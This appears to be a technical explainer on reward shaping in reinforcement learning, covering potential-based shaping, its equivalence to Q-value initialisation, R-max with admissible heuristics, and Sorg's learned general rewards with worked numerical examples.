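*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) extended shaping to planners that can't observe the state directly. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent plans with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. The potential is therefore a function of the belief, and can, for example, be higher when the agent is more certain about its surroundings.

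They used shaping because the planner's horizon was short. The term γΦ for the next belief gives the planner some indication of rewards beyond that horizon without a deeper search. They also wrote that optimising the shaped reward optimises the original reward. These two claims conflict for a planner with a fixed, short horizon. If shaping never changed which H-step plan ranked first, the planner would act as before and gain nothing.

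Eck and colleagues published a theorem in 2016 that resolves the conflict. As Grześ describes it, policy invariance holds as the horizon approaches infinity. Eck and colleagues also gave a condition under which, at a finite horizon, the best policy with shaping differs from the best policy without it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits them with emphasising that the original guarantee covers only tasks that go on forever or end in an absorbing state.

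For an ordinary Markov decision process with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the depth condition derived above gives the same limit. The influence of Φ is at most γᴴ times the range of Φ, which goes to 0 as H grows. This can be slow, since it takes 44 steps for the influence to fall below 1% of the range with γ = 0.9, and 459 steps with γ = 0.99. A full tree with two actions and no chance events has about 18 trillion branches at depth 44, so most planners that search the whole tree have to stop while Φ still matters.

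Grześ's rule sets the final potential to 0, which preserves the policy at every horizon and suits an agent learning from complete runs. He calls the rule complementary to the limit theorem, but acknowledges that planning needs a nonzero final potential, in which case only the limit theorem applies.

Before that limit, rewards that are equivalent for an unlimited planner can make a limited one behave differently. In the four-state task, all three of these reward functions rank every policy the same way when the returns are endless:

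| Depth H | Plain rewards | Shaped with Φ = V* | Shaped with Φ(A) = 20, others 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Right | Left |
| 2 to 8 | Right | Right | Left |
| 9 or more | Right | Right | Right |

The distance introduced earlier is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and it is 0 between any two of these three. That distance is not enough to predict whether replacing one reward function with another will change the choices of a planner with limited depth.

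## What did Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov show about agents that learn their model?

The planners discussed so far already had a model. Shaping helps an agent that is still learning in a different way, by changing what it tries first without changing the ranking of policies. In 2008, Asmuth and colleagues asked how to give this benefit to an agent that learns a model and plans with it. A result about agents without a model shows why this takes some care.

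### Shaping as a starting estimate

Q-learning is a standard method for learning without a model. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. When action a in state s earns a reward r and leads to s′, the agent computes the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adds a fraction α of it to Q(s, a). The table has to start with some numbers, often zeros.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. Suppose one learner receives the shaping bonus and starts from a table Q₀(s, a), while another receives no bonus but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amount at every step.

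The proof is by induction. Suppose that up to some step the unshaped learner's estimates exceed the shaped learner's by exactly Φ(s), as they do at the start. Writing Q for the shaped learner's table, the unshaped learner's error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can move outside the maximum:

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

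This is the shaped learner's error, with the bonus in square brackets. Both learners therefore change their tables by the same amount, so the tables still differ by Φ(s).

In the four-state task, let Φ = V*, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The shaped learner starts with all its estimates at 0, and the unshaped learner starts with estimates of 9 for both actions in S. Both go left and earn 1. The shaped learner's error is 1 − 9 − 0 = −8, so its estimate for going left falls from 0 to −4. The unshaped learner's error is 1 − 9 = −8, so its estimate falls from 9 to 5. Both learners now rate going left 4 points below going right, which neither has tried.

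The two learners have the same experiences only if they choose actions in the same way, so Wiewiora requires that the probability of each action depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This covers the usual rules, such as always taking the action with the highest estimate, taking it except for occasional random moves, or the Boltzmann rule. He notes that the result extends to other methods that learn from such errors. The potential must stay fixed, because no choice of starting values reproduces the effect of one that changes during learning, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

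For an agent with a table, Wiewiora advises filling the table with Φ and leaving the rewards unchanged. Shaping is still useful when a neural network replaces the table. Grzes and Kudenko (2009) observe in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that it isn't obvious how to set a network's weights so that its first outputs match a designer's guess, while adding a bonus to each reward is easy.

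The equivalence also explains how a badly chosen potential can slow an agent down without changing its final policy. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task if the starting estimates are too low. If they are too high and the environment isn't random, the time grows only polynomially, because trying an action lowers its estimate and the agent moves on to others.

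### Matching the potential to the starting estimates

Even a perfect potential can fail if the starting estimates don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko used Φ = V* on a 25 × 25 grid where the only reward came at the goal. When all estimates started at 1, or all at −1, the agent hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. By Wiewiora's result, this is equivalent to starting an unshaped learner at V* + 1 or V* − 1. At V* + 1, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise the best one, while at V* − 1 it may repeat a poor action it tried early because that action looks better than the untried ones. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took much longer to give steady results, and starting 0.01 lower solved that problem.

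They derived a general rule from the first update. If every estimate starts at Q_init, the agent's first target for an action is the shaped reward plus γQ_init. The estimate therefore rises if

shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q_init,

and falls if the shaped reward is smaller. Ideally, a move to a higher potential should raise the estimate, while a move to a lower potential, or no move at all, should reduce it.

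Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ = 0.9 and Q_init = 0. Moving from a potential of 5 to one of 6 adds a bonus of 0.4, so the shaped reward is −0.6 and the agent becomes less inclined to repeat a useful move. Subtracting 10 from every potential adds 1 to every bonus. The shaped rewards then have the intended signs: 0.4 for the useful move, −0.5 for standing still at the lower of the two potentials, and −1.5 for moving back.

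This shift causes a problem in tasks that end, because the final potential must stay at 0. Ending the task from the state whose potential was 6 brought a bonus of −6 before the shift and brings 4 after it. In the first updates, every ending becomes 10 points more attractive, whether it is the goal or a failure, so the agent may end its early runs as soon as it can. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable for short runs and for tasks where the difference between endings matters.

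A shift also can't give every small change in potential the right sign. With γ = 0.9, a rise from 9 to 9.5 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45, although the agent has made progress. With negative potentials, a fall from −9 to −9.5 earns a reward of 0.45.

### Why a planning agent forgets its starting values

Q-learning changes an estimate only a little with each experience, so the starting values influence the agent for a long time. An agent with a model can instead solve the Bellman equation for the whole model at once. A common method is value iteration, in which the agent repeatedly sweeps through all states and replaces each estimate with the result of a one-step look-ahead. Every sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

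*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) gives a formula for the number of sweeps needed to reach a given accuracy. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, 70 sweeps bring every estimate within 0.01 of the model's exact solution, from any starting values between 0 and 10. An agent that starts from Φ and one that starts from zeros therefore end with almost the same table each time they solve the model.

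Adding the bonus to the model's rewards doesn't help either if the model covers every action, because shaping leaves the model's best actions unchanged. Advice can make a lasting difference only where the agent has too little data to work out an action's value. Its effect there depends on how the learning algorithm treats actions the agent hasn't tried enough.

### How R-max learns

R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, assumes the best about such actions. The version that Strehl and colleagues analyse works as follows:

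1. For each action in each state, the agent counts how often it has taken the action and how often each next state followed. It also adds up the rewards.
2. Until the count reaches a threshold m, the action is unknown, and the agent gives it the value v_max, an upper limit on any possible return. If no reward exceeds R_max and γ is below 1, v_max can be R_max/(1 − γ).
3. When the count reaches m, the action becomes known. The average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states go into the model, and the agent ignores later observations of that action.
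4. Each time an action becomes known, the agent solves the model again, keeping the optimistic value for everything still unknown.
5. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest value. It makes no random moves, because the optimistic values already draw it towards unknown actions.

In the four-state task, suppose each run ends in A or G, after which the agent starts again in S. No run can return more than 10, so v_max can be 10. Nothing is random, so m can be 1. Both actions in S start with a value of 10. If the agent goes left first, it earns 1, and the value of going left drops to 1. On the next run it goes right and reaches B, where the only action is still unknown and has a value of 10. Going right is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent then collects the 10 points in B, and from the third run onwards it always goes right.

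A threshold of 1 is risky when outcomes are random. If going right slips to A with probability 0.2, one agent in five slips on its first attempt. Its model then predicts that going right always leads to A, so it goes left forever. With a threshold of m = 3, an agent makes this mistake only if its first three attempts all slip, which has a probability of 0.008.

### What the PAC-MDP guarantee promises

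R-max can make a mistake that lasts forever, so any guarantee about it has to allow some probability of failure. The usual guarantee is PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A step counts as bad if the agent's expected return from its current state, given how it will go on learning and acting, is more than ε below V*. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of bad steps is below some polynomial in the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

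The definition doesn't limit when the bad steps happen or how much return the agent loses on them. An agent could act well for a million steps, then enter a part of the environment it has never seen and act badly there for a while.

Strehl and colleagues prove the guarantee for R-max by considering a stretch of upcoming steps long enough that rewards beyond it hardly count. Suppose the agent is unlikely to take an unknown action during this stretch. Then its model is accurate for almost everything it will do, so its real return will be close to the value it has calculated. Because the agent overrates unknown actions, that value is at least about V*, and the current step is therefore not bad.

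If the agent is likely to take an unknown action, the step may be bad, but the agent will probably gain data. An action becomes known in a state once the agent has tried it there m times, so the number of bad steps is limited.

The first half of this argument depends on optimism. If the agent underrates an unknown action, it may follow a mediocre plan through known states forever, with an accurate model of them and no reason to try anything else. A designer who wants to give R-max advice about unknown states has to make sure the advice doesn't lead the agent to underrate unknown actions.

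### The shaped R-max of 2008

Asmuth and colleagues described shaping and model learning as two separate ways to reduce the number of trials an agent needs. Shaping identifies states that probably have a high value, and a model lets the agent learn more from each experience. They aimed to redefine shaping for the model-based setting so that one algorithm would have both advantages.

As Grzes and Kudenko report, they proved that R-max with potential-based shaping is still PAC-MDP if the potential is admissible, meaning that

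Φ(s) ≥ V*(s)

in every state. The word comes from path-finding, where an admissible estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. Here the designer is estimating reward instead of cost, so the estimate must never be too low. Ng and colleagues' theorem has no such condition. (Grzes and Kudenko went on to have the agent learn an admissible potential while R-max runs.)

The analysis compares the returns of whole trajectories. In notation that Grześ takes from the 2008 work, s̄ is a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, … and U(s̄) is its return. If s_N is the first unknown state on the trajectory, R-max assigns it the return

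U_Rmax(s̄) = truncated return over the first N steps + γᴺv_max.

A trajectory that never meets an unknown state keeps its ordinary return.

This formula is a truncated return plus a discounted leaf score, with L = v_max. R-max's planner treats an unknown state as a leaf. Strehl and colleagues build this into their proof by adding an imaginary state for each unknown action. The action leads to that state, where the agent stays forever and collects a constant reward that adds up to the optimistic value.

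These leaves lie at the edge of what the agent knows rather than at a fixed depth, and the edge moves outwards as the agent learns. The bonuses between the start and the edge cancel in the usual way. Grześ concludes that a state's potential stops affecting exploration once the agent knows that state, as long as any known state where the task ends has a potential of 0.

### The disputed v_max

In 2017, Grześ argued that the admissibility condition was unnecessary. He added the bonuses to the R-max return, let the middle terms cancel, and obtained

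shaped U_Rmax(s̄) = U_Rmax(s̄) + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

He wrote that the 2008 paper mistakenly added an extra γᴺv_max to the corresponding expression, and that this was why Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov had to require admissibility. In his own theorem, R-max stays optimistic if Φ is at least 0 in every unknown state and exactly 0 in known end states. Φ can take any value in all other states.

His proof first sets the potential of every unknown state to 0. The return of every trajectory from s₀ is then its ordinary R-max return minus Φ(s₀), so the agent explores exactly as it would without shaping. Raising the potential of an unknown state can only increase the returns of trajectories that end there, so the agent stays at least as optimistic.

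The theorem is right for the algorithm he describes, but his explanation of the earlier condition is harder to accept. An extra v_max at an unknown state would raise the state's score, which can't make an agent less optimistic, so the admissibility condition would become less necessary.

The disagreement more likely arises because "R-max with shaping" can mean two different algorithms. The derivation uses the equivalence proof's rule that a shaped planner with final values X(s) behaves like an unshaped planner with final values X(s) + Φ(s). Which algorithm results depends on the final value that the programmer gives to an unknown state in the shaped model.

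| Final value in the shaped model | Equivalent score with plain rewards | When is the agent optimistic? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Φ(s) | If Φ(s) ≥ V*(s) |
| v_max | v_max + Φ(s) | If Φ(s) ≥ 0, or slightly less strictly if Φ(s) ≥ V*(s) − v_max |
| v_max − Φ(s) | v_max | Always, but the advice has no effect |

In the first row, Φ replaces v_max. This is a natural choice when Φ is close to V*, because the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is then close to 0. In the second row, Φ is added to v_max, as in Grześ's equation.

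The two conditions are consistent because both ensure that the score the planner uses at an unknown state is not below V*. Φ must be at least V* when it is the whole score, but it only needs to be non-negative when it is added to v_max, which is already at least V*. The replacing version would explore exactly as the adding version does if it used the potential v_max + Φ, which is admissible whenever Φ is non-negative.

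Later accounts suggest different answers about which version Asmuth and colleagues used. Strehl and colleagues credit them with the method of building admissible heuristics into R-max, and in Strehl and colleagues' own R-max the heuristic replaces v_max. Littman is an author of both works. But Grześ discusses a return that contains v_max. The derivation does show that Grześ's theorem can't be used to drop the admissibility condition when Φ replaces v_max.

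### An example with two unknown states

A small example without discounting shows the difference. Let v_max be 100. The agent already knows a plan worth 50, and on each run it can instead go to one of two unknown states, X or Y. The designer gives X a potential of 20 and Y a potential of 60. X is actually worth 90 and Y is worth 30, so the potential is admissible at Y but far too low at X.

| Option | True value | Score in plain R-max | Φ in place of v_max | Φ on top of v_max |
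|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known plan | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| X | 90 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Y | 30 | 100 | 60 | 160 |

With Φ in place of v_max, the agent goes to Y, because 60 is more than 50. Once it learns that Y is worth only 30, it returns to the known plan. X has a score of 20, so the agent never goes there and loses 40 points on every later run. Further experience doesn't correct this, because the agent gathers no data about X.

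When Φ is added to v_max, the agent also goes to Y first. After learning that Y is worth 30, it tries X, which still has a score of 120, and then keeps choosing X. Plain R-max would also visit both states, but they would tie at 100, so the order would be left to chance.

If X is worth 10, both potentials are admissible, and replacing v_max with Φ works better. The agent skips X and loses nothing, while an agent that adds Φ to v_max visits X m times for no benefit. An admissible potential can therefore rule out parts of the environment, whereas in this example adding a non-negative potential to v_max changes only the order in which the agent explores them.

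Adding Φ to v_max can cause exploration that plain R-max would avoid. If Y turned out to be worth 100, no plan could be better, but the agent would still go to X next because its score is 120. A designer could subtract 60 from both potentials, lowering Y's score to 100 and X's to 60. The agent would still try Y first, but it would stop exploring once it had found a plan worth more than 60. However, the potential at X would now be −40, so Grześ's condition would no longer protect the agent. If X is worth 90 and Y is worth 70, the agent stops at Y and never finds the better state.

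A small underestimate does little harm, because the proof by Strehl and colleagues requires the agent's values to be no more than ε below V*. A potential that is too low by less than ε can therefore still satisfy the optimism condition. The agent would still go to X if the potential there were 89.

### How much does an admissible heuristic help?

Strehl and colleagues calculated what an admissible heuristic does to the guarantee itself. Their heuristic U(s, a) replaces v_max and can differ between actions. It must be at least Q*(s, a), and V_max denotes an upper limit on its values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no advice at all, the number of bad steps for R-max is at most of the order of

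|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

leaving out logarithmic factors. With a heuristic, the bound becomes

V_max³ |S| K / (ε³(1 − γ)³),

where K is the number of state-action pairs with U(s, a) ≥ V*(s) − ε. Without advice, V_max is 1/(1 − γ) and K is |S||A|, which gives the first formula again.

The heuristic improves the bound by reducing V_max and K. If the designer knows that no return can exceed half of 1/(1 − γ), V_max is halved and the bound falls by a factor of eight. Part of this reduction comes from the threshold m, which grows with V_max², so the agent needs only a quarter as many trials of each action. K falls because the agent will almost certainly never try a in s if U(s, a) is more than ε below V*(s), since some other action there always looks better.

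A heuristic that depends only on the state can't reduce K. For example, suppose a state is worth 5, its two actions are worth 5 and 1, and ε is 0.1. If the designer rates the actions at 6 and 2, the agent never needs to try the second one, and K includes only the first. An admissible potential of 6 for the state gives both actions a value of 6, so K includes both. In general, if Φ(s) ≥ V*(s) for every state, K includes every action in every state, and the bound can improve only through V_max.

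That makes the formula a poor measure of what a state potential does for the agent. In the example with X worth 10, the agent saves time because it never goes to X, yet K still includes all the actions in X. Strehl and colleagues say that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative for tasks that occur in practice. For a grid with 100 cells and four moves, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula without advice gives 40 trillion bad steps before constants and logarithms. Their lower bound on the number of bad steps any algorithm may need in the worst case is of the order of |S||A|/ε² times a logarithm, and |S||A|/ε² is only 40,000 here.

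Their bound for Delayed Q-learning improves more with an accurate state potential than their R-max bound does. Delayed Q-learning builds no lasting model and changes an estimate only after collecting m experiences of the action. Its bound includes the sum of U(s, a) − V*(s) over all state-action pairs where U(s, a) is larger than V*(s). In the state worth 5, giving both actions a value of 10 makes this sum 10, while a potential of 6 makes it 2. K in the R-max bound is the same in both cases.

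For the version that adds Φ to v_max, the same reasoning gives no improvement over plain R-max. Every score is at least v_max, so K includes all pairs, and the largest score is now v_max plus the largest potential. If potentials can be as large as v_max, the limit on the values doubles, and the cubed term makes the bound eight times as large. Grześ's condition keeps the agent optimistic but doesn't ensure that it learns faster.

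Detailed advice also makes R-max plan more often. In plain R-max, a state keeps the value v_max until all its actions are known, so the agent can wait until then to solve the model again. It therefore solves the model at most once per state, or 100 times on the grid. With a heuristic that differs between states or actions, the agent has to solve the model whenever any action becomes known, which can happen 400 times.

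## What can a general reward do that a leaf evaluation cannot?

For a planner, potential-based shaping changes only the scores of the leaves. Sorg and colleagues asked what a designer could gain by letting the agent's reward R(s, a, s′) be any function of a state, an action and the next state. They found that these general rewards can correct errors that a planner makes above the leaves, where leaf scores have much less effect.

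### The optimal reward problem

A reward function normally does two jobs: it measures how well the agent has done, and it is what the agent tries to maximise. Sorg and colleagues separate the two. The designer keeps one reward function for measuring success and gives the agent another to plan with. The optimal reward problem is to choose the agent's function so that its behaviour scores best on the designer's:

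R* = argmax over R of E[designer's return when the agent plans with R].

The expectation depends on what this agent does in its environment, including its mistakes, so two agents with the same task but different planning depths may need different rewards. Sorg notes that R* can never do worse than the designer's reward, as long as that reward is among the candidates. An agent without limits gains nothing from R*, because it already earns the highest possible return when it plans with the designer's reward.

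R* can look very different from the designer's reward. In one of Sorg's experiments, an agent learns by trial and error to feed itself on a 6 × 6 grid. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, but to catch a fish the agent must first carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. In runs of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent can learn to fish but has too little time left to benefit from it. The best reward Sorg found for these runs is positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. For runs of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favours fish and punishes eating worms. With the designer's own reward, the agent benefits from fishing only in runs of about 40,000 steps or more, even after Sorg added a constant to that reward and tuned it.

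### Two routes between the same states

Every potential-based reward is also a general reward, so general rewards can do at least as much. Sorg and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that general rewards can do strictly more. The proof needs only two trajectories, which both start in s₁ and end in s₃ two steps later, one passing through s₂ and the other through s₄. The task's own rewards are 0 on both.

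With any potential Φ, the bonuses telescope, and both trajectories have the shaped return

γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁).

Neither s₂ nor s₄ appears in this expression, so no potential can rank one route above the other, and neither can any leaf evaluation. A general reward gives the routes the returns

R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γR(s₂, a₂, s₃) and R(s₁, a₁, s₄) + γR(s₄, a₂, s₃),

which can differ. For example, a reward of −1 for moving into s₄ and 0 for everything else gives the first route a return of 0 and the second a return of −1. In the original proof, both routes use the same actions, so chance decides which one the agent takes. If different actions lead to s₂ and s₄, the same argument applies to the agent's choice between them.

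Sorg and colleagues call this property path dependence. A leaf evaluation cannot have it because L depends only on the final state. A programmer could get around this by storing the route in the state, for instance with a mark that shows whether the agent has passed through s₄, and then having L penalize the mark. This would increase the number of states, so UCT, which pools its statistics by state, would have less data for each one.

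General rewards are more flexible than leaf evaluations even in a one-step search, because they can depend on the current state and the action as well as on the leaf. A designer can encode a whole policy in the rewards by giving 0 for the desired action in each state and −1 for every other action. Sorg notes that a planner that searches the full tree then follows this policy at any depth, whatever its model predicts. However, the designer must already know the policy, and the planning contributes nothing.

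### Errors above the leaves

A reward that depends on the path doesn't help a planner that searches the full tree with a correct model, because V* at the leaves already makes its decisions optimal. Sparse sampling and UCT also make errors between the root and the leaves, so V* at the leaves doesn't guarantee that their decisions are optimal.

Sparse sampling estimates each action's value from a few random outcomes, so its estimates are noisy. It then takes the highest estimate at each state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a planner looks two steps ahead with C = 2 samples per action and γ = 1. The leaves are Gold, Silver and Dust, worth 10, 6 and 0, and the planner scores them correctly. From state P, the agent can take a path that always leads to Silver, or enter a room with two doors. Each door leads to Gold or Dust with equal probability, so the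 room is worth 5 and the path to Silver is better.

Two samples of a door give an estimate of 10 a quarter of the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 5 half the time. Because the planner uses the door with the higher estimate, it values the room at about 6.9 on average. It evaluates the room twice, once for each sample of the move into it, and averages the results. In 63% of the trees, the average is above 6 and the agent enters the room.

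Different leaf scores can't fully solve this. Suppose that in another state, Q, the agent chooses between a route that always leads to Gold and one that always leads to Silver. The planner chooses correctly there only if L(Gold) > L(Silver). But in 19% of the trees built from P, both evaluations of the room include a door with two Gold samples, so the room scores at least L(Gold) and the agent enters it. A general reward can instead subtract 5 for the move from P into the room. The planner's estimate for the room then never exceeds 5, so the agent always takes the path to Silver, and its choice at Q stays correct.

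UCT has a further problem, which Sorg and colleagues call search control bias. Its first trajectories include many poor moves, and their returns stay in the averages after the planner has found better moves. Suppose an action leads to a cell with four possible moves. One earns 10, and the other three end in pits and earn 0. UCT tries each move once before repeating any, so three of the first four trajectories earn 0. Even if every later trajectory earns 10, the average after 20 trajectories is only 8.5, so another action that always earns 9 still looks better. The average doesn't pass 9 until the 31st trajectory.

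Exact leaf scores don't correct the low average, because it comes from moves the agent would never make once it had finished planning. A general reward of 2 for stepping into the cell would raise the average after 20 trajectories to 10.5. With enough trajectories, the bias disappears even without this reward, so a corrective reward matters most when the planner has little time.

### Tuning the reward while the agent acts

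It is hard to work out R* by hand because it depends on how the planner errs. Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed an algorithm called PGRD, for policy gradient for reward design, that adjusts the agent's reward function according to the results the agent gets. The reward function contains adjustable numbers θ, which may simply be the entries of a table. The agent picks its real actions with the softmax rule, so a small change in θ slightly changes the planner's values and therefore the probability of each action. The effect on the logarithm of the probability of action a is

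τ[∇Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b|s)∇Q(s, b)], summed over the actions b,

where μ(b|s) is the probability of action b and ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to θ. For a table of rewards, each derivative of Q(s, a) is the discounted number of times the planner expects to collect that entry if it starts with a. The planner can compute these numbers while it computes Q. The extra work grows in proportion to the number of entries.

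PGRD keeps a running total z of these effects and shrinks it by a fixed factor at each step, so recent actions count most. When the designer's reward r arrives, the algorithm adds αrz to θ, where α is a small learning rate. If the recent actions led to reward, this update raises the entries of θ that made those actions more likely. The algorithm can also shrink θ slightly to keep it bounded.

In the four-state task, a one-step planner with plain rewards and τ = 1 goes left 73% of the time. When it goes right, z becomes 0.73 for the entry that rewards going right and −0.73 for the one that rewards going left. One step later, it earns the 10 points in B. If z shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and α is 0.01, the entry for going right rises by about 0.066 and the entry for going left falls by the same amount. A run that goes left earns only 1 point and moves both entries the other way by about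 0.003. Over many runs, the planner comes to go right more often than left, although it still looks only one step ahead.

In sparse sampling, the rewards don't affect which tree the planner draws, so PGRD can treat the tree as part of the agent's situation. Sorg and colleagues report that PGRD with sparse sampling converges, generally to a local optimum. In UCT, the rewards do affect which trajectories the planner simulates, but PGRD ignores this influence when it computes the derivatives, on the grounds that the influence vanishes as the number of trajectories grows. The approximation is less accurate with few trajectories, which is also when search control bias is largest.

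PGRD can also compensate for a wrong model. In one of Sorg's foraging experiments, the agents had a fixed model of a small grid that left out its internal walls. Agents at every planning depth he plotted eventually reached the best possible return, but they took more than ten times as long to learn as with a correct model. The one-step agent, which doesn't use the model, learned fastest.

### The Marble Maze experiments

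Sorg and colleagues compared general rewards with leaf evaluations in 5 × 5 grid mazes with 8 pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Each trial used a new maze, drawn at random from those with a solution. The designer's reward was 1 for reaching the goal. Reaching the goal or falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. A move failed with probability 0.2 and then took the agent to either side of its intended direction with equal probability. The agents learned the transition probabilities from experience.

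PGRD tuned two kinds of reward, both initially equal to the designer's. One was a table with an entry for each combination of state, action and next state. The other was potential-based, with one number per state, and therefore equivalent to a leaf evaluation. The experiments also included leaf scores from the exact V* and from SARSA(λ), a trial-and-error method that estimates values without accounting for how the planner works.

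In the first experiment, sparse sampling drew 2 samples per action at depths 1 to 4, with 100 trials for each learning curve. The second experiment used UCT with 100 trajectories per decision, at depths 1 to 15, with 50 trials. Its moves never failed, so that random outcomes could not be confused with search control bias. The results appear as learning curves for two of the depths in each experiment, without a table of values.

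| Rewards or leaf scores | Sparse sampling, depths 1 and 3 | UCT, depths 5 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward only | Better at depth 3 | Better at depth 15 |
| V* at the leaves | Better at depth 1 | Better at depth 5 |
| Leaf scores tuned by PGRD | Below the SARSA(λ) scores at both depths | Better at depth 5, where they beat V* |
| General rewards tuned by PGRD | Near-optimal at both depths | Near-optimal at both depths |

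A deeper search helps a planner that has only the designer's reward, because it finds the goal from further away. If the planner uses V* at the leaves, it already accounts for everything beyond them, and searching deeper mainly adds errors. Sparse sampling with four actions and two samples per action has 8 leaves at depth 1 and 512 at depth 3, yet the smaller tree led to better decisions. In the UCT result at depth 5, the tuned scores did better than V*, so V* is not always the best leaf evaluation for a planner with errors above the leaves.

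The general rewards did better than every leaf evaluation tested in the sparse sampling experiment, but they may not beat the best possible one. PGRD's leaf scores were worse than those from SARSA(λ), so PGRD had clearly not found the best scores. The general reward table also had many more entries to adjust. A leaf evaluation for this maze has 25 numbers, while up to 300 combinations of state, action and next state can occur. At depth 1, planning contributes little to the success of the general rewards, because PGRD then essentially becomes OLPOMDP, an earlier method that tunes a policy directly.

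### The same weights in Othello

Sorg's dissertation compares potential-based and path-dependent rewards with the same number of parameters in experiments on the board game Othello. Both use the same 64 weights, one for each square, to score a position by its pieces. The potential-based reward adds the score of the new position and subtracts the score of the old one. The path-dependent reward leaves out the subtraction, so the scores add up along the whole line of play. In each experiment, UCT planned with 100 trajectories and played Black against a fixed opponent that searched to the same depth with the designer's reward.

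At a depth of 2 moves, the path-dependent reward had no advantage. At 16, it beat all the leaf evaluations, which supports the explanation that general rewards help with search control bias. At 32, the best reward and the best leaf evaluation were statistically indistinguishable. Sorg suggests that the bias overwhelmed both methods because 100 trajectories were too few at that depth.

He also tested two of the trained agents against the opponent that looked 2 moves ahead. The 16-move agent with the path-dependent reward averaged about 0.94 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The other, a 2-move agent with leaf scores learned from self-play, averaged 0.88. Part of this difference may come from the deeper search rather than the reward.

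### What general rewards cost

Unlike potential-based shaping, a general reward is not guaranteed to preserve the best policies, and its influence need not fade as the planner searches deeper. A reward that penalizes fishing, for example, does so at every search depth. In Sorg's experiment with fish and worms, an agent whose reward was tuned for runs of 25,000 steps kept eating worms when it ran for longer, and an agent whose reward was tuned for 26,000 steps overtook it by fishing. A designer who later gives an agent more time or a faster computer may therefore have to tune its reward again.

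*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly warns that exploration bonuses change the task and, if they persist, may draw the agent away from the best policy. One remedy is to scale the bonuses down over time.

However, losing the guarantee is not always harmful. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a simplified task in which the agent reproduces a sequence of k symbols. Reproducing more of the sequence never reduces the total of any non-negative bonus that depends only on what the agent has observed so far, so the bonus and the task favour the same policies. If the agent is rewarded only at the end, in proportion to how many symbols it has reproduced, this result also requires γ > (k − 1)/k. With k = 10, the last symbol raises the reward from 0.9 to 1 but delays it by one step,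 so it is worth reproducing only if γ is above 0.9.

Searching for a good reward also takes time. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) point out in *Strong Mitigation* that earlier work largely ignored this time and showed only that good rewards exist, which they call weak mitigation. Strong mitigation requires that, given the same computing time per decision, an agent that spends part of it improving its reward does better than one that spends all of it planning with the designer's reward.

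The first test used a 5 × 3 grid where food worth 1 moved to a different corridor each time the agent ate it. The adjustable rewards included bonuses for visiting states the agent hadn't seen recently and for trying actions it had rarely taken. These bonuses help a planner search systematically when the food is beyond its horizon. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the agent did better if it used some of that time to improve the reward. With more time, it did better by searching deeper, and at depth 11 the planner with the designer's reward was already optimal.

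UCT agents showed the same pattern on a larger grid with pits. When the agents had a correct model, searching for a better reward helped if they had less than about 8 milliseconds per decision. When they had to learn the model, it helped at every time limit tested, partly because the bonuses made the agents explore and learn the model faster.

Bratman and colleagues also used PGRD with UCT in Othello, on 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 boards. At the largest setting, with 500 trajectories of depth 25, tuning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision. Even so, agents that tuned their rewards played better than agents that used only the designer's reward, given the same amount of time. The comparison didn't include agents that tuned a leaf evaluation, so it doesn't show whether that would have been an equally good use of the time.

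### Learned rewards after 2012

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) applied the idea to Atari games, using deep learning instead of small tables and hand-made features. Such methods matter for large tasks, where a table with an entry for every state, action and next state is impractical.

Another way to reduce search control bias is to change how the search picks its trajectories. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) does this for a program that asks questions to identify a target. When the program succeeds, it stores a bonus at every question on the path it took. In later, similar cases, it adds these bonuses to the UCT selection formula, so the early trajectories favour questions that have worked before. Sorg does not count UCT's exploration term as a reward, because the planner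 never considers several such terms in sequence. By the same reasoning, this bonus is not a reward either.

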